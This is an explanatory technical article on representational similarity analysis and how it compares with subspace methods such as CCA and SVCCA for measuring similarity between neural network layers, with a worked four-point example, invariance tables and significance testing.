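# Representational similarity analysis of neural network layers, and why it can report less similarity than subspace methods

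## What does it mean to compare two neural network layers?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. Each number in the new list comes from one unit, or neuron, and is called that unit's activation for the given input. The connections between units start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs are good enough. Training does not require any single unit to represent something a person would recognise.

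Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is one of several methods for putting a number on how alike two layers are. Nearly all of these methods begin with the same object. A researcher chooses n inputs, runs each one through the network and records the activations of the layer's p units. The result is the activation matrix, a table with n rows and p columns. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, define a layer's "representation" as exactly this table. A row holds the layer's whole response to one input, and a column holds the behaviour of one unit across all the inputs. If one reads the p numbers in a row as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a space of p dimensions and the layer becomes a cloud of n points. (Layers in image networks often produce grids of numbers, which researchers flatten into lists first.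 They also commonly centre the table by subtracting each column's average.)

A similarity measure takes the activation matrices of two layers and returns one score. The layers may belong to the same network or to different ones. The rows of the two matrices must correspond, so that row 17 in both is the response to the same photograph. The columns don't have to correspond, and the matrices can have different numbers of them.

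*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) lists some questions that a good similarity measure could help answer. Do networks of the same design learn similar representations when they start from different random weights? Which layer of one design corresponds to which layer of another? How much do the representations change with the training data? These questions matter in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Suppose a researcher finds a combination of units in one language model that tracks whether a text is in French. Whether the finding carries over to another model depends on what the two models share internally, and starting afresh with each model would take a lot of work.

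Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models can behave alike and still use dissimilar representations. If their outputs differ, though, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference.

### Why the units do not line up

Matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on is a poor way to compare two layers, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units are swapped along with their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, so nothing makes two training runs from different random starts arrive at the same order. The matching also fails when the layers differ in width, since a layer with 512 units cannot be paired one-to-one with a layer of 768.

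If two layers differ only in the order of their units, we can compare them by finding the right pairing. Mixing is harder to handle. For example, if two units in one network have activations u and v, and two units in another have activations u + v and u − v, no column of the first table matches a column of the second. But u and v can be recovered from the second network, since half the sum of its two units is u and half their difference is v. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use either version. Kornblith and colleagues give the general argument. If the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where X is the activation matrix, W the weights, β a constant and σ some fixed function, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged because XA·A⁻¹W = XW.

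Early studies do not agree very well on how much of this mixing happens in practice. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several networks and tried to align them in three ways: by pairing neurons one to one, by predicting one neuron from a few neurons of the other network, and by clustering neurons into groups that match many to many. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, summarise the results as overlapping subspaces with differing individual neurons. (A subspace here is the set of all weighted sums of a group of units.) Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of neurons in two networks such that every neuron in either group is, to within some tolerance, a weighted sum of neurons in the other. The networks differed only in their random start,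 yet their convolutional layers were less similar than researchers commonly expect. Kornblith and colleagues report that even the largest matching groups in intermediate layers were very small. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the strictness of this test, since recovering every neuron in a group is much harder than finding a partial overlap.

Neuroscientists face a worse version of this difficulty because they compare animals with one another and brains with computer models. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, considers a precise neuron-to-neuron mapping unlikely even between corresponding brain regions of two members of the same species. He suggests that representations at that scale are unique to the individual, like fingerprints.

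There are two broad ways around the problem. Suppose two surveyors have mapped the same ten towns on grids with different origins and orientations. One way is to find the formula that best converts the first surveyor's coordinates into the second's and measure how closely the results match. The other is to ignore the coordinates, have each surveyor list the distances between all pairs of towns, and compare the two lists.

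Subspace methods fit linear maps between the layers. For example, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of one layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. RSA instead reduces each layer to a table of distances between inputs, called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and correlates the two tables. For n inputs, an RDM has n rows and n columns whatever the width of the layer, so RSA doesn't need to match units between layers. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* similarly divides the literature on comparing brains and AI models into measures of geometry, which include RSA, and measures of prediction.

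### Turning the cloud and stretching it

Choosing a similarity measure means deciding which differences to ignore. A measure is invariant to a kind of transformation if applying such a transformation to either activation matrix leaves the score unchanged. As Klabunde and colleagues note, the measure then cannot distinguish two layers that differ only by a transformation of that kind. Ideally, a measure is invariant to the differences that do not matter for the purpose at hand and to no others.

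Two classes of transformation matter most for what follows. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the cloud of points, preserving the distance between every pair. It replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Reordering the units is a special case. An invertible linear transformation replaces X by XA, where A is any invertible matrix. This wider class includes all rotations and reflections, and also allows stretching or squeezing the cloud along particular directions and shearing it.

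Rotating a layer's activations preserves the distances between inputs, but stretching them along one axis can change which inputs are closest. For example, suppose a layer with two units maps inputs a, b and c to (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances are 3 from a to b, 4 from a to c and 5 from b to c. Rotating the points by 90 degrees moves b to (0, 3) and c to (−4, 0) but leaves these distances unchanged. Stretching the original points fourfold along the first axis moves b to (12, 0) and changes the distances to 12, 4 and about 12.6, so the nearest neighbour of a is now c instead of b. The layer now groups its inputs differently, although it has lost no information, since dividing the first coordinate by four recovers the original points.

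Multiplying every activation in a layer by the same positive number scales all the distances by the same factor, so their correlation with another layer's distances does not change.

Researchers disagree about whether a layer should count as the same after its activations are stretched. Raghu and co-workers, who introduced the subspace method SVCCA in 2017, used the cancelling argument given above to hold that a measure should not penalise a transformation that the following layer can undo without loss. Kornblith and colleagues find this intuitive but argue against it, mainly because training does not treat all linear transformations alike. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, at least in the linear case, where the mathematics is well understood. Stretching the activations therefore changes what a network learns next,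 even if a suitable change of weights would keep its present output the same. In the linear case, rotating the activations does not affect later learning.

Kornblith and colleagues took an intermediate layer from each of two trained networks with the same design but different random starts. They plotted the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, along each layer's two directions of greatest variation, and the two plots looked much alike. If the same directions are large across separate training runs, then the networks seem to have learned those sizes, and a measure that ignores size discards evidence. One plot of two components is weak evidence on its own, but Kornblith and colleagues also point to image-generation methods that successfully use distances inside a network, which would be odd if those distances meant nothing.

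The right invariance also depends on how the representations are used. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Even a rotation destroys the meaning of these axes, so a measure that compares them should not be invariant to rotation.

### How the comparison of distances came about

The idea behind RSA comes from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how a mental representation can resemble the object it represents. They observed that the representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon, even though it need not itself be square. They proposed comparing the relations among objects with the relations among their representations, and called a match between the two a second-order isomorphism. In 1998, Shimon Edelman built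 on this idea with a theory of vision in which the visual system represents the similarity between shapes rather than the geometry of each shape.

The idea reached artificial networks in the same year, through a debate in philosophy. Paul Churchland had suggested that concepts are positions in a space of neural activity, and that two concepts are alike if their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can't compare positions across two people without first knowing that their spaces have the same dimensions, which brings back the original problem. This is a version of the unit-correspondence problem. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that it is enough to compute the distances between all pairs of points in each space and correlate the two sets of distances, without matching the dimensions.

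One study compared small networks that had learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each network, it measured the distance between the hidden-layer responses to every pair of samples, then correlated these 196,251 distances between networks. In the first experiment, the networks had three hidden units (units between input and output) and received the samples in one of four numerical codes. Networks with the same code but different random starts correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different codes stayed above 0.8 for three of the codes and were somewhat lower for the fourth, which just numbered the samples in order. In a second experiment, the hidden layers had from 3 to 10 units, and networks of different widths had an average correlation of 0.934. The hidden layers correlated with the input patterns at only about 0.2 to 0.3, so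 the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

In the second experiment, networks that used the original light readings and networks that used the numbered samples correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell tentatively attributed to shorter training. The high correlations may also partly reflect the task, because every successful network had to separate the same five colours, and that alone would make many of the distances agree. Still, the experiments showed that one can compare layers of different widths without matching individual units. Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000.

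The name comes from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), where they wanted to test computer models of vision against brain recordings. A model has units and a brain scan has voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and there is no known matching between the two. They therefore proposed computing a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for each system and comparing the RDMs. The same method made it possible to compare recordings from single cells in monkeys with brain scans of humans. Kriegeskorte reports that the distances correlated between the two species in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The method became widely used in the field, and the 2008 paper has been cited more than 3,300 times, according to *The topology of representational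 geometry*.

In 2018 Barrett and colleagues presented CCA and RSA side by side as ways of comparing artificial networks, but the two do not measure the same quantity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that researchers typically rely on a single measure, although the measures are "not interchangeable". The stretched layer above shows why. CCA counts the layer and its stretched copy as identical, but stretching changes the distances RSA uses, and even which input is nearest to a. With trained networks, nobody knows beforehand whether one layer is a stretched copy of another, an approximate copy, or something else, and the scores can differ widely. One comparison of two language models gave 0.70 by a subspace method and 0.195 by RSA, so the models seem largely alike by the first score but not by the second.

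## How is an RSA score computed?

RSA starts from the activation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs. Within each layer, researchers compute the distance between every pair of rows and enter it in that layer's RDM. They then list the distances from each RDM, with the pairs in the same order, and compute the RSA score as the correlation between the two lists.

An RDM for n inputs has n² entries, but researchers keep only the n(n − 1)/2 above the diagonal, which makes 6 distances for 4 inputs and 499,500 for 1,000. The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it, because the distance from input i to input j equals the distance from j to i. The diagonal contains only zeros, because each input is at distance zero from itself. *NeuroRA*, which describes a software package for these analyses, warns that some earlier studies included the diagonal and got misleadingly high correlations.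 The zeros are in the same places in every RDM, so they match however different the two layers are.

Klabunde and colleagues write the procedure as s_out(v(S), v(S′)). An inner function compares rows two at a time to fill the tables S and S′. Then v lists the entries from one half of each table, and the outer function s_out compares the two lists. Researchers choose both functions, so RSA is a family of measures. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven formulas for the inner function and eleven for the outer one.

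### Four inputs in two layers

Suppose two layers have two units each. Layer A maps inputs a, b, c and d to (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Layer B maps them to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). In both layers the points form a rectangle with sides of 3 and 1, wide in A and tall in B. The diagonals have length √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.16.

The RDM of layer A, with ordinary straight-line distances, is:

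| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| **b** | 3 | 0 | 3.16 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 3.16 | 0 | 3 |
| **d** | 3.16 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The RDM of layer B is:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.16 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 3 |
| **c** | 3 | 3.16 | 0 | 1 |
| **d** | 3.16 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The list of distances for the pairs ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd is 3, 1, 3.16, 3.16, 1, 3 for layer A and 1, 3, 3.16, 3.16, 3, 1 for layer B.

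There are three common ways to compare two such lists, u and v. Cosine similarity is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. For the four points, it is 32/40, or 0.80. Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each list's mean from its entries, and gives −0.38. Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank in its list, then applies Pearson's formula. Tied distances share the average of their ranks, so A's list becomes 3.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 1.5, 3.5 and B's becomes 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 1.5. The Spearman score is 0.50.

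The same two layers therefore score 0.80 with cosine, −0.38 with Pearson and 0.50 with Spearman. In both layers, the diagonal pairs, ad and bc, are the furthest apart, but the sides differ. In A, a is close to c and far from b, and in B it is the reverse. Spearman uses only the rank order of the distances, so it counts the step from 3 to 3.16 as heavily as the step from 1 to 3, and the match on the diagonals outweighs the mismatch on the sides. Pearson uses the distances themselves, and the diagonals are barely longer than the long sides, so the match on the diagonals raises the score only a little. The cosine score is high mainly because distances are never negative, and two lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine however badly they match.

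Each comparison discards something different. Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the distances. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant added to all of them. Spearman correlation ignores everything except their order, so it doesn't matter to Spearman whether the RDM contains distances or squared distances. It matters to the other two:

| Comparison of the RDMs | Euclidean distance | Squared Euclidean distance |
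|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Pearson | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's τa | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Kendall's τa, in the last row, compares how the two layers order each pair of distances. Of the 15 pairs here, 8 have the same order in both layers, 4 have opposite orders, and 3 are ties, so τa is (8 − 4)/15. Mistakes in handling the RDM can matter as much as the choice of formula. For example, correlating all 16 entries of the two tables, including the diagonal, raises the Pearson score on Euclidean distances from −0.38 to 0.44. An RSA score is therefore incomplete without its settings, since even its sign may depend on them.

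*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends comparing ranks, because a brain scanner may distort distances in a way that preserves their order but not their proportions. Activations read directly from a network don't have this distortion, so the argument is weaker for comparing two layers, and a researcher who cares about the sizes of the distances has reason to prefer Pearson or cosine. Van den Bosch and co-workers likewise advise a comparison that uses proportions when a model predicts actual distances, because it detects differences between models more easily.

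Tied distances cause another problem for rank correlations. Nili and co-workers simulated the brain responses of 12 people to 92 images by adding noise to a known set of distances, then compared several candidate RDMs with the responses. The true RDM scored highest with Kendall's τa, but with Spearman it scored lower than two cruder candidates that only sorted the images into categories and so predicted many equal distances. Distances computed from real activations are seldom exactly equal, and Nili and co-workers consider Spearman a good alternative when no candidate predicts ties. Van den Bosch and co-workers recommend a variant called ρa, which averages the Spearman score over all ways of breaking the ties. For the four points, ρa is 0.46.

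### Other ways to measure the distance between two inputs

The Euclidean distance between rows x and y is √Σₖ(xₖ − yₖ)², where k runs over the units. Many researchers drop the square root because the squared distance is the sum of the units' separate contributions.

Cosine distance is 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). It depends only on the angle between the two rows, not their lengths, so two inputs that activate the same units in the same proportions have a distance of zero even if one activates them ten times as strongly. Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two rows across units. It discards each row's mean as well as its length. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that it equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the rows after each is shifted to mean zero and scaled to length one.

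According to Klabunde and co-workers, *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) used correlation distance to build the RDMs and Spearman correlation to compare them. Correlation distance suits brain scans fairly well for two reasons. Neuroscientists often study a region's average activity separately, so they want the pattern analysis to exclude it. A voxel also blends the responses of many neurons, which exaggerates the part of the signal they all share. The second reason does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers can read every unit exactly.

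Van den Bosch and co-workers describe a drawback of correlation distance. If two stimuli produce only noise, their patterns will be uncorrelated, so r is near 0 and the distance is near 1, which looks large even though nothing in the patterns distinguishes the stimuli. In the four-point example, correlation distance is undefined because the row for input a is (0, 0) and has no variance to divide by. Cosine distance is also undefined there because the row has length zero.

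The two RDMs in a comparison can use different distances. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* compared the responses of groups of neurons with the positions of objects on a screen, using correlation distance for the neurons and Euclidean distance for the positions. It compared the two RDMs by Spearman correlation, which doesn't require the two sets of distances to be proportional.

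### Which changes to a layer leave the score alone

With Euclidean distance, the invariances follow from simple algebra. Adding the same list of constants b to every row does not change the difference between two rows, since (x + b) − (y + b) = x − y. A rotation or reflection Q changes the difference to (x − y)Q, whose squared length is (x − y)QQᵀ(x − y)ᵀ. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, this equals the squared length of x − y, and the distance is unchanged. Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor, which does not affect cosine similarity or the Pearson and Spearman correlations.

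If the units are stretched unequally, with unit k multiplied by sₖ, the squared distance becomes Σₖsₖ²(xₖ − yₖ)². Distances then grow by a larger factor for pairs of inputs that differ mostly along a heavily stretched unit than for other pairs, so the comparison step cannot generally cancel the change.

Layer B is layer A with the first unit divided by 3 and the second multiplied by 3. Because a and b differ only in the first unit, the squared distance between them falls from 9 to 1. The squared distance between a and c, which differ only in the second unit, rises from 1 to 9. These changes lower the Pearson score from 1 to −0.38, although CCA gives the two layers a perfect score of 1.

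Changing the distance changes the invariances. The table shows what happens to the RSA score, in general, when one layer's activations undergo each change:

| Change to the activations | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | same | same | same |
| Rotating the cloud | same | same | changes |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | same | same | same |
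| Adding one number to every unit | same | changes | same |
| Adding a different number to each unit | same | changes | changes |
| Multiplying each input's row by its own positive number | changes | same | same |
| Stretching units unequally | changes | changes | changes |

Rotation changes the score under correlation distance. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of −1, so their correlation distance is 2, the largest possible value. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which have a correlation of 1 and a correlation distance of 0. The Euclidean distance is √2 before and after. Correlation distance changes because it subtracts each row's average across units, and rotation can change that average.

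Klabunde and colleagues accordingly list RSA in its original form as not invariant to rotation. They list it as invariant to shifts, but this holds only if the shift adds the same number to every unit. The rows (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1. Adding 10 to the first unit turns them into (11, 2, 3) and (13, 2, 1), with a correlation of 0.98, so the correlation distance falls from 2 to about 0.02. Centring an activation matrix subtracts a different number from each unit, so researchers who use cosine or correlation distance can get different scores depending on whether they centre first. Centring does not affect scores based on Euclidean distance.

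### Testing a score by shuffling the inputs

An RSA score can be high by chance, particularly with few inputs. To test for this, researchers shuffle the input labels of one layer, so that the row for a photograph of a dog in one layer might be paired with the row for a teapot in the other. They recompute the score, repeat this many times, and count how often a shuffled score matches or beats the real one. Shuffling the rows of the activation matrix reorders the rows and columns of its RDM in the same way. This procedure is also called the Mantel test, and *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* uses it with 999 shuffles.

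The p-value estimates the probability of a score at least this high if the layers are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives it as (1 + m)/(K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles and m is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing. Adding 1 to both m and K counts the true pairing as one of the possible pairings, so the p-value is never zero.

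Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so we can score them all. The Spearman score is 1 for four of them, 0.5 for eight, −0.5 for eight and −1 for four. The true pairing scored 0.50, and 12 of the 24 orders score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.5 and the score provides no evidence that the layers are related. Swapping the labels b and c in layer B gives a perfect score, because the two rectangles have the same shape and differ only in which inputs are at which corners. The cosine score of 0.80 is misleading because it is below the 24 orders' average of 0.85.

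When the inputs are shuffled, the probability of a perfect score is 1 in 6, because 4 of the 24 possible orders produce one. Shuffling the six distances one by one instead would wrongly give a probability of 1 in 90, because the list for layer B has 90 distinct arrangements and only one matches the ranks of layer A exactly.

The two calculations disagree because the distances are not independent observations. As *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* explains, each entry in an RDM depends on two response patterns, and each of those patterns also helps determine the other entries in its row. If the response to one of 1,000 inputs changes, 999 distances can change. The distances also constrain one another, because if a is close to both b and c, then b and c cannot be far apart. A standard significance test for a correlation would treat the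 499,500 distances as separate pieces of evidence, when there are only 1,000 inputs. Shuffling whole inputs preserves these dependencies.

Nili and colleagues put the minimum for the test at seven inputs, because six can be ordered in only 720 ways, and their software requires at least 20. Comparisons of artificial networks rarely run into this limit, because running more inputs is easy. A more common problem is that, with enough inputs, even a very low score can be significant. In the simulation described above, several candidate RDMs had very small correlations with the simulated brain responses, yet all but one were significantly related to them (by a different test, across people). A small p-value is evidence that two layers have something in common, but it does not measure how similar they are.

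The shuffling test has two other limits. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so that every pairing would be equally likely if the layers were unrelated. Successive frames of one video hardly meet this condition, because a thousand nearly identical frames contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. The test is also unsuitable for testing whether layer A resembles layer C more than layer B does. Nili and co-workers point out that shuffling simulates layers with no relation at all, whereas the question here is whether A and B are equally related to C.

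### Noise, noise ceilings and new inputs

RSA has changed substantially since 2008, mostly to handle noisy brain recordings. van den Bosch and colleagues explain that noise tends to make measured distances too large. In a space with many dimensions, a random error is nearly always close to perpendicular to the line between two points, so it increases the distance between them. If each of p units has independent noise with variance σ², the measured squared distance is on average 2pσ² above the true one.

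Suppose both units in the four-point example have a noise variance of 0.5. Every squared distance then rises by 2 on average, so layer A's values of 9, 1 and 10 become 11, 3 and 12. Comparing these average distances still gives a Pearson score of −0.32, because adding a constant doesn't affect Pearson correlation. The cosine score rises from 0.65 to 0.77, although the layers are no more alike. If some inputs produce noisier responses than others, or if the errors for different inputs are correlated, the distances rise by different amounts and their order may change.

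A cross-validated distance removes this bias by using repeated measurements. Researchers multiply the difference between two patterns in one measurement by the difference in another, (x₁ − y₁)·(x₂ − y₂), instead of squaring a single difference. The subscripts number the measurements. Errors in separate measurements are independent, so they cancel on average, leaving the true squared distance. The result can be negative by chance, and van den Bosch and co-workers advise keeping negative values because replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias. They also recommend giving less weight to noisy or strongly correlated measurement channels, as the Mahalanobis distance does. They call the cross-validated version of this distance crossnobis.

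These corrections matter less when both systems are artificial. A trained network normally returns exactly the same activations each time it receives the same input, so there is no measurement noise to remove. Noise is present if the network has a random element, such as dropout, which switches off units at random, or if one of the two systems is a brain.

The dependence between distances affects the score as well as its significance, because Pearson and cosine comparisons weight all entries equally, as if they were independent. Van den Bosch and co-workers recommend "whitened" versions, which adjust the weights for the expected correlations between errors in the distances. In their earlier work, these versions were better at telling competing models apart. If the noise is independent and equally large throughout, the whitened cosine score equals linear CKA, which compares tables of dot products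 between inputs and gives 0.22 for the four points. A modern RSA toolbox therefore includes a measure that machine-learning researchers usually treat as a separate method.

Noise also limits the score, because even a perfect model of a brain region would correlate at well below 1 with an unreliable recording of it. Nili and co-workers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the score that the true model would be expected to reach given the noise in the data. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the group's average RDM and take the mean of the correlations. This bound is slightly too high because the average includes that participant's own data. For the lower bound, they leave that participant out of the average, which makes the bound slightly too low because the average then rests on less data.

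If the ceiling is 0.35, a model that scores 0.3 explains nearly everything that could be learned from the data, and better measurements would be more useful than a better model. If the ceiling is 0.9, a model with the same score is missing something. Van den Bosch and co-workers illustrate this with data simulated from the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with all of the network's layers as candidates. RSA correctly picked that layer, whose score was not significantly below the ceiling. The test was fairly easy because the correct answer was among the candidates.

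Two fixed networks without noise have a ceiling of 1, so noise cannot explain a low score between them. RSA scores between several training runs of the same design, each from a different random start, are still a useful guide to how much agreement one can reasonably expect. If two of these runs score 0.6, a score of 0.6 between two different designs does not look low.

An RSA score also depends on the choice of inputs, and another 1,000 photographs would give a somewhat different score. Researchers estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing inputs at random from the original set and recomputing the score. The spread of the scores indicates how much the result depends on the particular inputs. However, if an input is drawn twice, the distance between its two copies is zero, which brings back the diagonal entries that RSA leaves out. *Computational mechanisms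 underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* avoids this by drawing 90% of the inputs each time, without repeats.

Many brain studies test only whether a result holds across people. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, point out that such a test doesn't justify expecting the same result with new stimuli. They developed a method that resamples people and stimuli together. Simply resampling both overstates the uncertainty because it counts the measurement noise about three times, so their method corrects for this. A comparison of two particular trained networks requires resampling only the inputs. A claim about two designs in general also requires several training runs of each, which are resampled as people are in a brain study.

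## How do subspace methods score the same two layers?

RSA compares the rows of an activation matrix, while subspace methods work with its columns. Each column is a vector in a space with n dimensions, one for each input. The weighted sums of a layer's columns form its column space, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat a layer as this subspace, so comparing two layers means measuring how nearly their subspaces coincide.

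### From two matrices to a list of correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from 1936. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers with p₁ and p₂ units, where p₁ is the smaller number. The calculation has three steps:

1. Centre both matrices. The correlation between two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for each column space. This is a set of columns that have length 1, lie at right angles to one another and have the same weighted sums as the layer's own columns. If no unit is a weighted sum of the others, one such basis is Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and likewise for Q_Y.
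3. Multiply the bases to get Q_XᵀQ_Y and compute the singular values of the product. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest.

The third step works because any weighted sum of X's units that has length 1 can be written as Q_Xu, where u is a vector of length 1, and any such sum of Y's units can be written as Q_Yv. The correlation between the two sums is uᵀQ_XᵀQ_Yv, and its maximum is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y. The next singular value is the highest correlation between two weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair. *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) describes canonical correlations as the cosines of the angles between two subspaces. A value of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction, and a value of 0 means that the remaining directions are at right angles.

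In the four-point example, the centred columns of layer A are (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1, so dividing by the lengths gives the orthonormal basis (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The centred columns of layer B are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5), with lengths 1 and 3, and dividing by those lengths gives the same basis. Q_AᵀQ_B is therefore the identity matrix and both canonical correlations are 1, although RSA with Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation gave these layers a score of −0.38.

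The difference between A and B disappears in the second step, when each column loses its original length. The difference between X and XM also disappears, for any invertible matrix M. The columns of XM have the same set of weighted sums as the columns of X, so the basis computed from XM can differ from Q_X only by a rotation or reflection, which does not change the singular values.

### Two averages under one name

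Researchers usually reduce the canonical correlations to a single score, either their mean, ρ̄ = Σρᵢ/p₁, or the mean of their squares, R² = Σρᵢ²/p₁. Klabunde and colleagues list both as standard choices, and papers may call either one "CCA similarity". Raghu and colleagues use the mean, while Kornblith and colleagues report both.

Canonical correlations lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square is never higher than their mean. For example, correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.50 and a mean square of 0.36. Without the individual correlations, we can't convert one into the other exactly. If the mean is 0.70, the mean square can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.70. It is 0.49 if all the correlations are equal and 0.70 if they are all 0 or 1. A reader who compares scores from two papers therefore needs to check which formula each paper used, as well as the name of the measure.

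Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean square is the fraction of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on Y explains. Statisticians also call it Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination, and some statistical packages report the sum of the squares as Pillai's trace.

### The case for ignoring linear maps

The main argument for CCA is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map of the activations, or a constant added to each unit, with a suitable change of weights and biases. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, consider CCA especially suitable for neural networks because a layer's activations typically go through a linear map before further use.

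Raghu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two small networks that learned the same toy task from different random starts. The most active units in the networks' last hidden layers responded quite differently across the inputs, but the best-matched weighted sums of units were nearly identical, apart from their sign. Someone comparing only individual units would have concluded that the networks had learned different things.

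If two trained networks get a perfect CCA score of 1 at some layer, then weights exist that would let the rest of one network use the other's activations. The networks' actual weights need not be related in this way. The argument for linear invariance assumes that the next operation is a weighted sum, but many networks first apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each unit separately. If M mixes the units just before this function, later weights generally cannot undo the mixing. The argument is therefore stronger for activations that go straight into a weight matrix than for activations that go into ReLU.

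Kornblith and colleagues point out that no similarity measure can be invariant to rotation and to the scale of individual units but still detect shearing. Every invertible matrix is the product of a rotation or reflection, a separate scaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection. A measure that is invariant to each of these is therefore invariant to all invertible linear maps, including shears.

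### SVCCA drops the weak directions

CCA gives equal weight to every direction in a layer, even one along which the activations hardly vary, and this can make the score unstable. If the activations vary a thousand times less along one direction than another, the second step of CCA magnifies the weak direction, and any errors in it, a thousandfold relative to the strong one. Björck and Golub relate the sensitivity of the result to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) repeats this warning for comparisons of neural representations.

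Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore removes the low-variance directions first. It computes a singular value decomposition of each centred matrix, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and keeps just enough of them to explain a chosen share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA on the directions it kept. Raghu and colleagues report the mean canonical correlation as the SVCCA score.

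To test how many directions a network needs, they also ran SVCCA on two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then restricted a 512-unit layer to the 25 best directions. Without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with the full layer. Keeping random units or the most active ones required many more dimensions for the same accuracy. This is good evidence that much of the layer was unnecessary for the task. However, both baselines used individual units, so the comparison does not show whether the CCA step found better directions than singular value decomposition alone would have.

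Stretching a layer can lower the SVCCA score by changing which directions are weak enough to be removed. In layer A, the first unit accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%. In layer B, the shares are reversed. With the usual 99% cut-off, SVCCA keeps both directions in each layer and gives a score of 1. With an 80% cut-off, it keeps only the first unit of A and the second unit of B, which are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

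The score also depends on how the cut-off is defined. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to 99% of the variance, which is proportional to the squared singular values, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. Under that formula, the shares in layer A are 75% and 25%, so an 80% cut-off keeps both directions and the score remains 1. Papers also use different cut-offs; *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features* (2021) keeps 99.99% of the variance instead of the usual 99%.

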